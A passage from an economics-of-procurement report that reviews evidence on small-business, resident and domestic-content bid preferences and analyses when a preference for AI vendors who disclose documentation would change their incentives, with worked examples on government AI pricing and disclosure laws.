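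The same pressure that saves the government money also drives B out. If B bid anyway, the credit would lower the average price from 106 to 103.93. If B drops out and C still bids, perhaps because C can reuse an old proposal, the price can reach 115.50, about 9% more than with no credit.

Having more favoured firms can limit the damage. Say a second favoured firm, D, has a cost of 106. The credit gives A no advantage over D, so A has to lower its bid to 106 even when B is absent. A preference that only one vendor can meet is therefore much riskier than one that several can meet. A preference may also bring new favoured firms into the auction, since it raises their expected profit. Mummalaneni (2023), in *Vendor Pricing and Participation*, found that vendors who lost a preference through a rule change dropped out.

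A preference can raise costs more by changing which firms bid than through all its other effects. For one common type of California road project, Krasnokutskaya and Seim estimated that a bid discount meant to give small firms a quarter of the money would raise costs by 0.23% if the same firms kept bidding, but by 7.8% if large firms could choose not to bid.

### Laboratory tests

When two groups of sellers have different costs, economists usually can't solve exactly for the best sealed bids. They approximate those bids by computer, but real people may not bid that way. For *Can Affirmative Action Be Cost Effective?*, Corns and Schotter (1999) therefore ran price-preference auctions in a laboratory, with low-cost and high-cost sellers. They discounted the high-cost sellers' bids when choosing the winner and compared the actual bids with the computed ones.

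Cho, Wooten and Fry report in *Helping hampered bidders* that low-cost sellers bid more aggressively once there was a preference. With the preference at a suitable level, the buyer saved more from those lower bids than it lost by paying high-cost winners more. Camboni and colleagues add that the favoured group won more often. The experiment supports the theory's central claim that the savings from pressure on rivals can outweigh the added expense of selecting costlier firms. As with the theory, the main practical difficulty is that choosing the right level of preference requires knowing both groups' costs. Experimenters know these costs because they assign them, but a government buying AI does not know them.

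In later experiments, people have tended to depart from the computed bids in ways that help the buyer. Hellerstein and colleagues found that quotas saved more than they had predicted. Cho and colleagues tested subsidies, which pay a favoured winner a bonus on top of its bid, and sellers responded in the expected direction but bid too aggressively. In Camboni and colleagues' experiment, where bidders earned the preference by investing more, the preference didn't raise the price the buyer paid, though theory predicted it would. Companies that bid for a living may not make the same mistakes, so a government shouldn't budget on the assumption that they will.

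Schotter and Corns's result also applies only to a fixed number of bidders, as Krasnokutskaya and Seim point out. It is good evidence of how sellers bid once they are in the auction, but a government can't use it to predict how many strong firms would respond to a preference by pursuing another tender instead.

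## What have small-business and domestic-content preferences cost?

In the main field studies of road contracts, the effect of 5% credits for small or local firms ranged from cutting government costs by 0.4% to raising them by about 4%. A credit's cost depends mostly on whether the strongest firms keep bidding. Set-asides have generally done worse than credits. Federal rules that favour American goods cost more than $100,000 per job created.

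### Two estimates for California's roads

California applies its 5% small-business credit to road projects that use only state money, but not to those with federal aid. *Are bid preferences benign?* (Marion, 2007) compared the two groups and found that procurement costs were 3.8% higher where the credit applied. Participating firms bid much as auction theory predicts, but fewer of the low-cost large firms participated.

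Marion also estimated the efficiency loss, meaning the extra resources used when a costlier firm does the work. This loss would have been about 0.1% of procurement costs if the same firms had kept bidding. It was 3.6% when Marion accounted for the large firms that stopped bidding, or 27 cents for each additional dollar that went to small businesses. If the preference had not affected which firms bid, a 5% preference would have been close to the best possible rate.

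Krasnokutskaya and Seim studied only state-funded projects, 697 of them from 2002 to 2005, and found a smaller effect. They estimated that the state's costs were within 1.5% of what it would have paid without the programme. They could not observe the same auctions without the credit, so they inferred each firm's costs from its bids and simulated the auctions without it.

To see how anyone can infer a cost from a bid, take the simplest case, with *n* similar firms and no credit:

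*c* = *b* − (1 − *H*(*b*)) / ((*n* − 1) *h*(*b*))

Here *b* is the firm's bid and *c* its cost. *H*(*b*) is the probability that any one rival bids *b* or less, and *h*(*b*) is the rate at which that probability rises. The fraction is the firm's markup. A firm that raises its bid by a dollar earns a dollar more if it wins but is less likely to win, and at this markup the two effects balance. If three firms bid and their bids are spread evenly between 100 and 140, a bid of 110 implies a markup of 15 and a cost of 95. Krasnokutskaya and Seim's version also allows for the credit and for differences between large and small firms. They inferred the cost of preparing a bid from how many of the firms that bought the plans went on to bid, and put it at 2.2% to 3.9% of the project's estimated cost.

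In their simulations, the 5% credit raised the state's total costs by about 0.5%. The average effect ranged from a 0.9% decrease for small rural road repairs to a 2.4% increase for large ones. Large firms became 3 to 5 percentage points less likely to bid and small firms 2 to 7 points more likely, so the number of bidders hardly changed. Expected profits rose by about 10% for small firms and fell by 8% for large ones.

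California wanted small firms to get 25% of the programme's money, but they got only 15.45%. They won 39% of the contracts, but most of those were for small projects. The credit changed the winner in 5% of projects. That count uses only the bids firms submitted, so it leaves out any project that a large firm would have won if it had bid. In Krasnokutskaya and Seim's simulations, the credit raised small firms' chances of winning by about 4 to 6 percentage points when firms could change their decisions about whether to bid, at least twice as much as when those decisions were held fixed.

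The overall cost stayed low partly because small firms often had lower costs than large firms on rural road work, though they had higher costs on most urban work.

### What happens when an analyst ignores entry

Krasnokutskaya and Seim show the danger with a medium-sized urban road repair, which resembles about 30% of the projects in their data. Without a preference, the job would cost the state about $475,000. Two small firms and three large ones might bid, and the small firms have higher costs.

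If officials want small firms to win a quarter of such jobs, an analyst who ignores how the discount changes which firms bid would recommend a 50% discount. The analyst would predict a 0.23% increase in the state's cost, but the increase is 7.8% because some large firms choose not to bid.

An analyst who allows for entry would choose a discount of about 20%. That is enough because the credit attracts small bidders as well as helping them once they bid. The same error appears when Krasnokutskaya and Seim work out how to give small firms 25% of the money across the whole programme:

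| | Sample project | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|
| Discount that seems necessary if entry is ignored | 50% | 45% |
| Predicted cost increase at that discount | 0.23% | 1.43% |
| Cost increase once firms decide whether to bid | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| Discount that is actually necessary | 20% | 15% |
| Cost increase at the smaller discount | 3.2% | 1.4% |

The best group to favour can change when firms choose whether to bid. With a fixed set of bidders, giving small firms a 20% discount would save the state a little on the sample project, as the theory of favouring the weaker group suggests. But if firms can opt out, the same discount raises the cost by 3.2%. The cheapest policy is then a 50% discount for large firms, which saves about 2.2% by attracting more of the strongest competitors.

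### Why the two California studies differ

Marion compared actual prices on state-funded and federally funded projects, while Krasnokutskaya and Seim compared actual auctions with simulated ones. The latter two pointed out that federally funded projects have their own preference, through rules about subcontractors. Those projects also differ from state-funded ones in ways that researchers can observe, and so perhaps in ways they can't. Some of Marion's 3.8% may therefore reflect differences between the projects rather than the credit. But if the subcontracting rules made federal projects more expensive, the comparison understates what the credit cost.

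The simulations may understate how many firms the credit deterred, because they treat the firms that bought the plans as the only possible bidders. A large firm that knew about the credit and never bought the plans doesn't count as a lost bidder.

Together, the two studies seem to support an increase of between 0.5% and 4%. Their estimates of its size differ much more than their explanations of its cause.

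### Credits and set-asides in timber sales

The US Forest Service sells timber, so a preference costs it money by lowering the price it receives. Athey, Coey and Levin (2013), in *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions*, studied 1,330 of its sales in California, including 163 that it had reserved for small firms. They built their model using only the sales open to all firms, then used it to predict prices and numbers of bidders in the reserved sales, a test that most simulation studies do not include. The predictions were within 5% of the actual figures.

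Reserving a timber sale for small firms cut revenue by about 5% and reduced the total value the sale created by 17%, mainly because large mills could make better use of the timber. Revenue would have fallen by 30% if reserved sales had not attracted more small bidders than open sales.

Athey and colleagues then simulated a subsidy, under which a small firm that won would pay somewhat less than it bid. This works much like a price credit. Averaged over all the sales, including the open ones, the policies compare as follows:

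| Policy | Price per thousand board feet | Sales won by small firms | Value created per thousand board feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | $98.30 | 53.2% | $119.30 |
| Actual policy, with some set-asides | $97.70 | 59.6% | $116.60 |
| Set-asides chosen to minimise the loss | $98.70 | 58.9% | $118.70 |
| 6% subsidy on every sale | $101.90 | 59.6% | $119.10 |
| 20% subsidy on every sale | $106.40 | 70.8% | $117.60 |

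With a 6% subsidy, small firms would win as many sales as they did under the actual policy, and the Forest Service would earn about 4% more. It would also earn more than with no preference. Most of that gain comes from additional small bidders.

This is the most encouraging result for credits in the literature, but it depends on the model's assumption that every potential large bidder takes part in all but the smallest sales. The model therefore can't show a credit driving large firms away from the sales where they matter most, as Marion found on California's roads. The assumption may suit timber, where large mills had a big advantage and would probably have kept bidding. Athey and colleagues note that large road contractors in California had little cost advantage. A credit there would put less useful pressure on them and could more easily lead them to skip an auction.

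Set-asides don't always cost money. The economist Jun Nakabayashi studied Japanese public construction and found that without set-asides, so many small and medium-sized firms would leave the market that the government's costs would rise overall. A set-aside may pay off over several years if it keeps future competitors in business, but this effect would not show up in a study of individual auctions.

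### Two programmes that saved money, or could have

New Mexico gives resident firms a 5% discount on road projects that only the state funds. Rosa (2018), in *Resident Bid Preference, Affiliation, and Procurement Competition*, estimated that the discount lowered the cost of a typical project by 0.4%, or $17,330.

The evidence for that saving is thin. Only 23 of the 376 contracts in the data, from 2010 to 2014, had the preference, so Rosa relied heavily on a model and simulated one representative project. Ten resident firms and two non-residents might have bid on it. With so many favoured firms competing, none could safely raise its price by much. Rosa also allowed for local firms' costs tending to rise and fall together, because the firms share suppliers and subcontractors. Treating the costs as unrelated would have changed the estimated price by 3.3%, far more than the preference did.

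Residency in this programme is partly a legal status, since about 60% of the non-resident bidders had their main office in New Mexico. To qualify as resident, a firm must have paid property tax in the state for at least five years and must draw at least 80% of its workforce from there. A contractor could eventually meet those conditions, but not in the four weeks between the advertisement and the bid deadline.

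Virginia let each buyer decide how large a preference to give. Mummalaneni studied auctions from 2006 and 2007, mostly for cheap standard goods such as canned food and office paper. Officials could choose a favoured vendor that wasn't the lowest bidder, but they didn't announce beforehand how much extra they would pay. The lowest bidder won 81% of the time. In most of the other auctions, the winning bid was less than 8% above the lowest, though in about 5% of all auctions the gap was at least 21%. Mummalaneni estimated that the median preference was below 1%, so officials mostly didn't use their power to favour vendors.

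A stronger preference, with the discount varied from auction to auction, could have cut spending by nearly 12% compared with no preference, because the non-favoured vendors were charging high markups. Varying the discount would have saved 9% compared with the best single fixed rate, which implies that the best fixed rate would have saved only about 3% compared with no preference.

Even those savings disappeared when the state changed who qualified. In the first year, the favoured group included small firms and all firms owned by women or minorities, and its costs were much higher than those of other vendors. In the second year, only small firms qualified. The two groups then had similar costs, so a preference could no longer create extra competition. The definition of a favoured firm determined whether the programme could save money, though officials may regard that definition as a purely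 social or political choice.

### Subcontracting goals

A subcontracting goal is a target for how much of the work the main contractor gives to favoured firms. The contractor can meet it by changing which firms it hires, just as it can to earn California's credit for hiring small subcontractors.

The measured cost of these preferences is usually low, but it can look high if a comparison ignores differences between projects. *Disadvantaged Business Enterprise Goals in Government Procurement Contracting* (De Silva, Dunne and colleagues, 2011) examined 3,059 Texas paving auctions, some of which had goals for hiring small firms owned by women or members of minority groups. Bids were about 5% higher on the projects with goals, after adjusting for size, place and date. But those projects also involved around 82 separate tasks on average, compared with 41 for the others. Accounting for the number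 of tasks reduced the difference to 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Texas had set goals for complicated projects, which cost more. Similarly, if an agency asked for extra disclosure mainly on its riskiest AI purchases, the disclosure would look more expensive than it was.

Rosa (2021), in *Subcontracting Requirements and the Cost of Government Procurement*, estimated that New Mexico's subcontracting goals increased the money going to disadvantaged subcontractors by 13.8% and raised the state's costs by only 0.2%. Contractors who missed a goal had to show they had made a good-faith effort to meet it, and they could face a fine.

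Rosa argues that the goals cost little because they made the bidders more alike. A contractor that does all the work itself has private knowledge of its costs, which lets it charge a higher markup. When every bidder hires from the same pool of subcontractors, each has less private knowledge and has to bid closer to cost. In Rosa's model, the lower markups almost cancel out the added cost of using more expensive subcontractors.

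In 1996 California's voters passed Proposition 209, which ended goals based on race or gender in state-funded contracts. Prices on those contracts then fell by 5.6% relative to federally funded ones, which still had goals, according to a later study by Marion cited in *Efficacy of a Bidder Training Program* (De Silva, Hubbard and Kosmopoulou, 2013). So the Texas and New Mexico results don't establish that such goals cost little everywhere.

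De Silva, Hubbard and Kosmopoulou studied a way to help small firms without favouring their bids. From 2001, Texas used volunteer mentors to train small and minority-owned firms to bid for road contracts, at a cost of about $200,000 a year. Trained firms bid lower than comparable untrained ones, and other firms' winning bids were lower when a trained firm took part. Firms chose whether to enrol, so training may not explain all of the difference. Still, such a programme adds competitors without giving strong firms a reason to stop bidding.

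Paying firms to bid is a more expensive way to attract them than offering a bid discount. In three of Krasnokutskaya and Seim's sample projects, payments would have cost the state 10% to 14% more than the discount if they were set to meet the small-firm target and to reduce large firms' profits by no more than the discount did.

### The price of buying American

Domestic preferences can be far larger than 5%. Krasnokutskaya and Seim cite a rule that adds 50% to foreign bids on defence contracts when officials compare bids. More generally, the Buy American Act of 1933 requires federal agencies to buy goods manufactured in the United States, with a minimum share of American components, unless a waiver applies.

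In *The Increasing Cost of Buying American*, Bombardini, Gonzalez-Lira and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of the Buy American Act per job created. Using records of individual federal contracts, they compared the import shares of government and private purchases in each industry and found that the government imports far less. But foreign firms might avoid federal contracts for other reasons, such as the paperwork. To separate those reasons from the Act's effect, they looked at goods the government buys for use abroad, which the Act doesn't cover. On their most cautious assumptions, the Act caused only about half of the gap. They then used a trade model to simulate the economy without the Act.

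| Policy | Manufacturing jobs | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on foreign finished goods, main estimate | About 100,000 | $132,100–$137,700 |
| The same limits, cautious estimate | Just over 50,000 | $111,500–$132,300 |
| Raising the American share of components from 50% to 75% | 41,300 more | $154,000–$237,800 |

This cost is a dollar loss to the whole economy, so it can't be compared directly with the percentage increases for road contracts. It is lower than a 2020 estimate by the economists Hufbauer and Jung, who put the cost to taxpayers at more than $250,000 per job. Their estimate relies on national statistics that assume the government imports the same share of each industry's goods as other buyers do. Bombardini and colleagues argue that such data can't be used to measure how much the rules restrict the government in particular.

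The rising cost in the last row matters for any preference with a threshold. A threshold that most suppliers already meet costs little but also achieves very little. In 2014, the 50% rule on components constrained only computers and electronics, because suppliers in other sectors already met it. The 75% threshold, due by 2029, will constrain several more sectors. It costs more per job partly because the newly protected industries spend a smaller share of their money on labour.

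Governments have continued to tighten these rules. The trade publication Construction Dive reported that manufactured products used in federally funded highway projects obligated from October 2026 must contain at least 55% domestic content by cost.

The median electric bus bought by a US transit agency in 2024 cost $1.1 million, according to *Paying Less for Public Transit Buses* (Bou Sleiman, Glaeser and colleagues, 2025). Singapore bought 300 electric buses from the Chinese manufacturer BYD for $333,000 each. US agencies that use federal money must buy buses with at least 70% domestic materials and final assembly in the United States, but these prices don't show how much of the gap those rules cause. *Paying less for public transit buses*, Brookings' summary of the same research, reports that two firms won more than half of all transit bus contracts between 2019 and 2023.

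The domestic-content rule doesn't account for the whole difference. The same summary describes one agency that paid $450,000 each for 65 diesel buses and another that paid more than $950,000 each for ten similar ones. The rule applies to any agency that spends federal money on buses, so it can't easily explain why one paid twice as much as the other. Small orders probably raise the price as well. The bus figures show what a government can pay when it has few suppliers, but they don't measure what a preference costs.

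### What carries over to disclosure

The finding most likely to hold for a transparency preference is that its effect on which vendors bid matters more than its effect on the amounts they bid. Marion, Krasnokutskaya and Seim, and Athey and colleagues used different methods and disagreed about the cost of credits, but all found that estimates can be badly wrong if they ignore vendors' decisions about whether to bid. An agency that tried a transparency preference would need to record which vendors read the solicitation and didn't bid, because the bids it received would not show whether the preference had driven anyone away.

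The timber results also add field evidence to the theoretical case for a modest credit over a set-aside. But the percentages in these studies don't carry over to transparency preferences, which are mainly meant to produce better information about quality. The percentages describe the price at award and mostly take the quality of the work as given.

The biggest difference is that a firm's size and origin are nearly fixed during an auction. A large contractor facing California's credit could cut its bid, accept a lower chance of winning, or not bid. An AI vendor under a transparency preference could also disclose and earn the credit itself. If strong vendors do that, fewer of them will leave than we would expect from Marion's result. The evidence from road contracts is a better guide for a reseller that can't get the information from its upstream developer, because it can't earn the credit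 by disclosing.

The argument that a preference saves money by putting pressure on strong firms is also weaker when vendors can choose whether to qualify. The pressure exists only while some bidders have the credit and others don't. If every vendor discloses, the credit no longer affects the ranking, and the government gets the documents but no extra competition. That could be a complete success for a transparency preference, though it would be a failure for a small-business programme because no firm would have gained an advantage.

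The two kinds of programme therefore need different measures of success. California could judge its credit by the share of money that went to small firms, but an agency can't judge a transparency preference by the share of contracts going to vendors that disclose, since some of them would have disclosed anyway. Contractors in the New Mexico subcontracting programme did change their conduct, but they also used at least one disadvantaged subcontractor on 62% of the contracts without a requirement. Counting every compliant contract as the programme's achievement would have greatly overstated its effect. An agency would need to record what each vendor already disclosed before announcing the preference.

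## When does it pay a vendor to disclose in order to win?

Disclosure pays when the profit from the contracts a vendor wins because of it exceeds the cost of documentation plus any business lost because rivals or litigants read what the vendor published. A modest scoring preference could plausibly make disclosure profitable for a specialist firm that often bids on government work. A frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) may earn so little from government that it would disclose only what does almost no harm to its commercial business.

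### Quality that only the winner pays for

Economists have a standard model of firms that compete on quality as well as price, from Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*. Each firm offers a price *p* and a quality *q*, and the buyer ranks the offers with a scoring rule. Let *s*(*q*) be the credit for quality, in dollars, and *c*(*q*) the firm's cost of delivering that quality. The score is *s*(*q*) − *p*, and a firm that wins earns *p* − *c*(*q*). To reach some score *S*, the firm has to charge *s*(*q*) − *S*, so its profit if it wins is:

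*s*(*q*) − *c*(*q*) − *S*

Only the first two terms depend on quality, so the firm offers the quality whose credit exceeds its cost by the most. If tougher rivals raise the score it needs to win, it cuts its price and offers the same quality.

Suppose an agency gives credit for testing that the winner will carry out on the agency's own data:

| Testing offered | Credit in the score | Cost to the firm | Credit minus cost |
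|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Basic | $40,000 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Full | $60,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 |

This firm will offer basic testing. Moving to full testing would add $20,000 to its score at a cost of $30,000, and it could get the same $20,000 by cutting its price by that amount. (This works only if a dollar of price always counts the same. It doesn't under a formula that awards points for the lowest price divided by the firm's own price.)

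Che also found that buyers do best when they reward quality by less than its value to them. This reduces the strongest bidder's profit, which is also why it can be worthwhile to favour weaker firms. Suppose two firms in an open auction can each do the basic job for $100,000. An upgrade worth $35,000 to the buyer would cost one firm $10,000 and the other $30,000. If the score credits the full $35,000, the second firm can bid as low as $130,000 with the upgrade, so the first firm wins at about that price. If the score credits only $15,000, the second firm drops the upgrade and can bid as low as $100,000. The first firm still offers the upgrade, but the smaller credit means it can win only at about $115,000, which saves the buyer $15,000.

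Lowering the credit risks losing the upgrade. If the upgrade would cost both firms $30,000, neither offers it for a $15,000 credit, and the buyer ends up $5,000 worse off than with full credit. The best rule balances this possible loss against the possible gain from a lower credit. It also requires the buyer to commit to the lower credit in advance, which is difficult in a federal tradeoff procurement.

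Before setting a transparency preference, a buyer should decide whose benefit counts. Public disclosure also helps people outside the agency, so its full value may be well above what one agency would pay for it. An agency that set the credit below what disclosure is worth to the agency itself would probably reward public disclosure too little.

In Che's model, a single hidden trait determines all of a firm's costs. Asker and Cantillon (2008) let firms differ in several ways at once, so the cheapest supplier of the basic product may not be the cheapest at providing extra quality. This is closer to the AI market, where a reseller might offer a chatbot at a low price but find it very expensive, or impossible, to document how someone else trained the model.

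### Paying before the award

In Che's model, firms pay for quality only if they win. Some disclosure works this way, such as a promise to report later changes to the AI model. But a vendor has to run its bias tests and write its model card before it bids, and it can't recover the cost from the buyer if it loses. It can, however, reuse the documents in other bids. Whether the expense is worthwhile therefore depends partly on the vendor's chance of winning, which its rivals affect.

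Disclosure looks more like an investment made before an auction. In *Investment Incentives in Procurement Auctions* (Arozamena and Cantillon, 2004), a firm can spend money to lower its costs, and its rivals can see that it has done so. A transparency preference would have a similar effect, because a firm that earns a credit can beat a given rival bid at a higher price, just as a firm with lower costs can beat that bid at a higher profit.

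Arozamena and Cantillon compared two kinds of auction. In a first-price auction, the usual kind in government, the winner receives what it bid. When rivals see that a firm has become stronger, they lower their own bids, which takes away some of the firm's gain from investing, so firms invest too little. In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder wins but receives the next-lowest bid. Every firm then does best to bid its true cost, whatever it knows about the others, so rivals don't change their bids when a firm invests.

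Grimm, Mengel and colleagues tested this in laboratory auctions with two bidders each. Participants invested more often before second-price auctions, as the theory predicts. They also bid lower than predicted in both kinds of auction.

The theory is less settled than it was. *Investments in First-Price and Second-Price Procurement Auctions* (Ceesay, Doni and Menicucci, 2026) examines a wider range of investments, in a model with two sellers and three possible cost levels. It finds cases where the rival bids less aggressively after the investment, and cases where the first-price auction encourages more investment. The older result assumes, roughly, that investing leaves a firm better placed even when its costs turn out high. A percentage credit probably meets that assumption, since it helps the vendor whether its costs are high or low. So rivals will probably bid somewhat more aggressively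 against a vendor that discloses.

Rivals can respond to a disclosure only if they know about it. They can read a public model card, but they may not learn what a vendor gave one agency in confidence. This gives vendors another reason to prefer confidential disclosure if both kinds earn the same credit.

Ceesay and colleagues also found that, in second-price auctions, the stronger seller always has more to gain from a small investment. The same logic applies to a price credit, which has value only when the vendor wins. A vendor that bids 20 times a year collects a $20,000 advantage six times if it wins 30% of its bids, but only once if it wins 5%. A price credit therefore encourages struggling newcomers least, though a newcomer that was narrowly losing most of its bids could gain more than this count implies.

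Mougeot and Naegelen (1998), in *Faut-il interdire la discrimination dans les marchés publics ?*, studied a government that prefers national firms and can't observe how hard the winner works to reduce its costs after the award. They found that the best award rule favours some firms, and that accounting for this hidden effort doesn't change the rule. By analogy, an agency may do better to govern a vendor's conduct during the contract through the contract's terms than by giving more points in the scoring.

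### The condition for disclosing

A vendor that makes *N* bids a year, earns a margin of *m* on each contract it wins, and wins with probability *w*₀ makes *N* × *m* × *w*₀ a year. If disclosure raises its chance of winning to *w*₁, it makes *N* × *m* × *w*₁, minus the yearly cost of documentation, *C*, and the commercial harm, *H*. It gains from disclosing if:

*N* × *m* × (*w*₁ − *w*₀) > *C* + *H*

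The margin is profit before the cost of documentation, and the gain in the probability of winning should account for rivals' more competitive bids. With 20 bids a year, a margin of $100,000 per contract and a gain of 5 percentage points, the expected extra profit is 20 × $100,000 × 0.05 = $100,000 a year. Disclosure pays if documentation and commercial harm together cost less than that.

The 5-point gain is illustrative, since nobody has measured how much a transparency preference would raise a vendor's chance of winning. California's credit for small firms changed the winner in about 5% of projects, but that figure doesn't measure how much the credit raised any one firm's chance of winning. If the true gain were 1 point, disclosure would be worth only $20,000 a year to this vendor.

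A vendor can also benefit by charging more. Suppose it wins a quarter of its 20 bids, each against a rival price of $400,000. A 5% credit would let it charge up to $20,000 more on each of its five contracts and still win them, if its rivals didn't change their bids. That also comes to $100,000. The same vendors would win and the government would pay more, though it would get the documents.

A preference changes a vendor's decision only when *C* + *H* is above zero and below the gain from winning more. If the total is negative, perhaps because hospitals and banks also want the documents, the vendor already had a reason to publish them. If the total is above $100,000, the vendor in the example does not disclose and accepts a lower chance of winning. An agency that wants a particular document should therefore ask roughly what it costs vendors to provide it.

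Much of the expense comes in the first year. If a vendor spends $250,000 to build its testing records and $20,000 a year to maintain them, it needs more than three years to recover the investment from a gain of $100,000 a year. A preference as short-lived as OMB's disclosure memo would mostly attract vendors whose records were nearly ready.

### A specialist and a frontier developer

A company that sells fraud-screening software to state benefit agencies, and depends on government contracts for most of its income, would gain a lot from winning more of them. Disclosure would put little commercial business at risk, although rivals might learn from the company's test reports. The main obstacle is the cost of staff and testing, which the company has to spread over a small number of bids. It could afford $100,000 if it made 20 bids a year, but only $25,000 if it made five.

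For a frontier developer the obstacle is commercial harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gets less than 1% of its annual revenue from government contracts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Suppose disclosure raised such a company's success rate with government buyers from 25% to 30%. Its government revenue would grow by a fifth, which is less than 0.2% of its total revenue. If the same disclosure cost it even 0.2% of its commercial sales, by showing competitors how to improve their models, for instance, the company would be worse off. (This assumes similar profit margins on both kinds of business.)

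The prize is still large in dollars. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) put Anthropic on track for nearly $50 billion in annual revenue, and 0.2% of that is almost $100 million, more than any plausible team of technical writers would cost. So a frontier developer should be willing to spend money on documents that don't help its rivals, such as clearer accounts of known limits or test results on government tasks. It will be much less willing to describe its training data in detail.

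Anthropic may be unusual, because its legal dispute with the US government in 2026 over whether federal agencies would ban its models may have held down its government sales. Other vendors may depend more on government sales, but those sales would have to be a far larger share of revenue to change the calculation much. Even if they were 10% of revenue, the same improvement in success rate would be worth 2% of total revenue, and a company might reasonably fear losing that much by giving away its training methods.

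Many sellers fall between these two cases because they deal with government directly but build on another company's model. For example, the design software company Figma's AI features for federal agencies run on Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). Under a transparency preference, such a seller would gain from disclosure, while the model's developer would bear most of the commercial harm.

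The seller could pay the developer for the information, but one seller with $100,000 a year to gain can't offer much to a company with billions in revenue. Fifty such sellers could together offer $5 million, but if the developer published the documents, every seller could use them whether or not it had paid, so each would prefer to let the others pay. A large developer might still respond if many of its customers asked for the same thing. It could also share the documents in confidence with only the sellers who paid, but then the public would learn nothing.

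### When every vendor qualifies

If disclosure pays for one vendor, it may pay for its competitors too, and the advantage disappears once they all qualify. The incentive does not disappear with it. Take two equally matched vendors that compete for the same 20 contracts a year, each with a margin of $100,000. Disclosure costs $60,000 a year, and a vendor that is alone in disclosing takes 5 percentage points of winning probability from the other. The table gives the first vendor's yearly gain or loss compared with neither disclosing:

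| | Rival doesn't disclose | Rival discloses |
|---|---|---|
| First vendor doesn't disclose | $0 | −$100,000 |
| First vendor discloses | +$40,000 | −$60,000 |

The first vendor is $40,000 better off disclosing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both disclose. Each still wins half the contracts but is $60,000 worse off than before. If either stopped disclosing, it would lose another $40,000, so both keep their documentation up to date even though the preference no longer changes who wins.

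The vendors would therefore be better off if the agency dropped the preference, and they might well lobby for that even after they had all complied.

In a crowded market, a smaller share of vendors may disclose. With 30 equally matched vendors, each wins about 3.3% of the time, so a vendor that refuses to disclose can't lose more than 3.3 percentage points. On the same 20 contracts, that is about $67,000 a year. If disclosure costs $80,000, the last vendor won't disclose, even though the first one to do so might have gained more than $80,000. Vendors would keep disclosing until the next one would no longer profit from it. Those with low documentation costs would disclose, and the rest would accept a slightly lower chance of winning.

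### What is 5% of a dollar?

A percentage credit is worth very little when the price is close to zero, as it was for about a year when the US government bought the best-known AI products. Under its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates terms with technology companies for the whole federal government. In August 2025, it announced that each agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA, 2025). Google's Gemini cost $0.47. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 AI orders under the programme, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

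A 5% credit for transparency is worth five cents on a $1 bid. A points system can also fail to reward transparency when bids are this low. If price carries 30 points, awarded in proportion to the lowest bid, a $0.47 bid gets all 30 and a $1 bid gets 14.1, so a 53-cent difference would outweigh 15 points for transparency. An agency that can afford every product on offer also has little reason to make vendors compete.

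Some of these prices have now ended. GSA's *Buy SI*, a purchasing page that uses the government's newer term "super intelligence", gave these terms in late November 2026:

| Product | Price to agencies | Until |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
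| Perplexity Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

Developers measure use in tokens, which are small pieces of text. The ChatGPT agreement has no minimum order or access fee, according to GSA's September announcement, so an agency's bill depends entirely on how much it uses. If that use would cost $1 million at list price, the agency pays $500,000, and a 5% credit on that bid is worth $25,000.

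That is a real incentive again, but officials would have to estimate the bill to apply the credit. Two models may need very different numbers of tokens for the same task, so a credit on the price per token could favour the one that costs more to use. The $25,000 is also small compared with the discounts. If a rival with the same list price and usage gave 40% off, it would charge $600,000, and a 5% credit would fall far short of the difference.

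The nominal prices also show that the margin on the first contract can be a poor measure of what winning is worth. A vendor that charges $1 presumably expects to earn its money later. Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, quoted in FedScoop, argued that the promotions would leave agencies dependent on the product and in a weaker bargaining position once they had built their work around the tools. In the disclosure condition, *m* should therefore include expected profit from renewals. A vendor that hopes to make $2 million from an agency over several years has a strong reason to win the first contract, even at $1, and would disclose a good deal for a few points that improved its odds.

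Those points may have little effect at renewal. By then, staff have learned the product and stored their projects in it, so a rival's better documentation is unlikely to persuade the agency to switch. The incumbent therefore has less reason to disclose anything new. A transparency preference is probably strongest before an agency's first large purchase, which many federal agencies have already made. GSA still has bargaining power whenever it negotiates a government-wide agreement, and it could ask for documents then without running a scored contest.

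### Purchases with no contest

A scoring preference works only where officials compare bids. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchasing in seven cities and found that cities often acquire AI without a conventional competitive solicitation. A tool may cost too little to require one, a vendor may offer it free, or a supplier may add AI features to software that a city already uses.

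Interviews in seven cities can't establish what share of AI spending avoids competition. But the effect on a vendor is easy to calculate, because *N* should count only bids in which disclosure earns credit. If 12 of the specialist's 20 yearly sales opportunities involve no scored comparison, the value of a 5-point gain falls from $100,000 to $40,000.

Vendors that don't want to disclose might also steer more sales through those routes, by offering a free pilot or keeping their price just below the level at which a city has to invite bids. Unlike a scoring preference, a minimum requirement that applied to every purchase, however small, would cover these sales.

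### Disclosure the law already requires

A preference also adds nothing if the law already requires the vendor to disclose the same information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report with each new model, including details such as its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers from January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and give technical information to companies that build on their models.

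The law already requires covered developers to disclose documents like these, so giving credit for them would reward developers for obeying the law. It would also put smaller firms at a disadvantage, because a specialist not covered by these laws might have to spend $60,000 on documents to earn the same credit that a frontier developer got at no extra cost.

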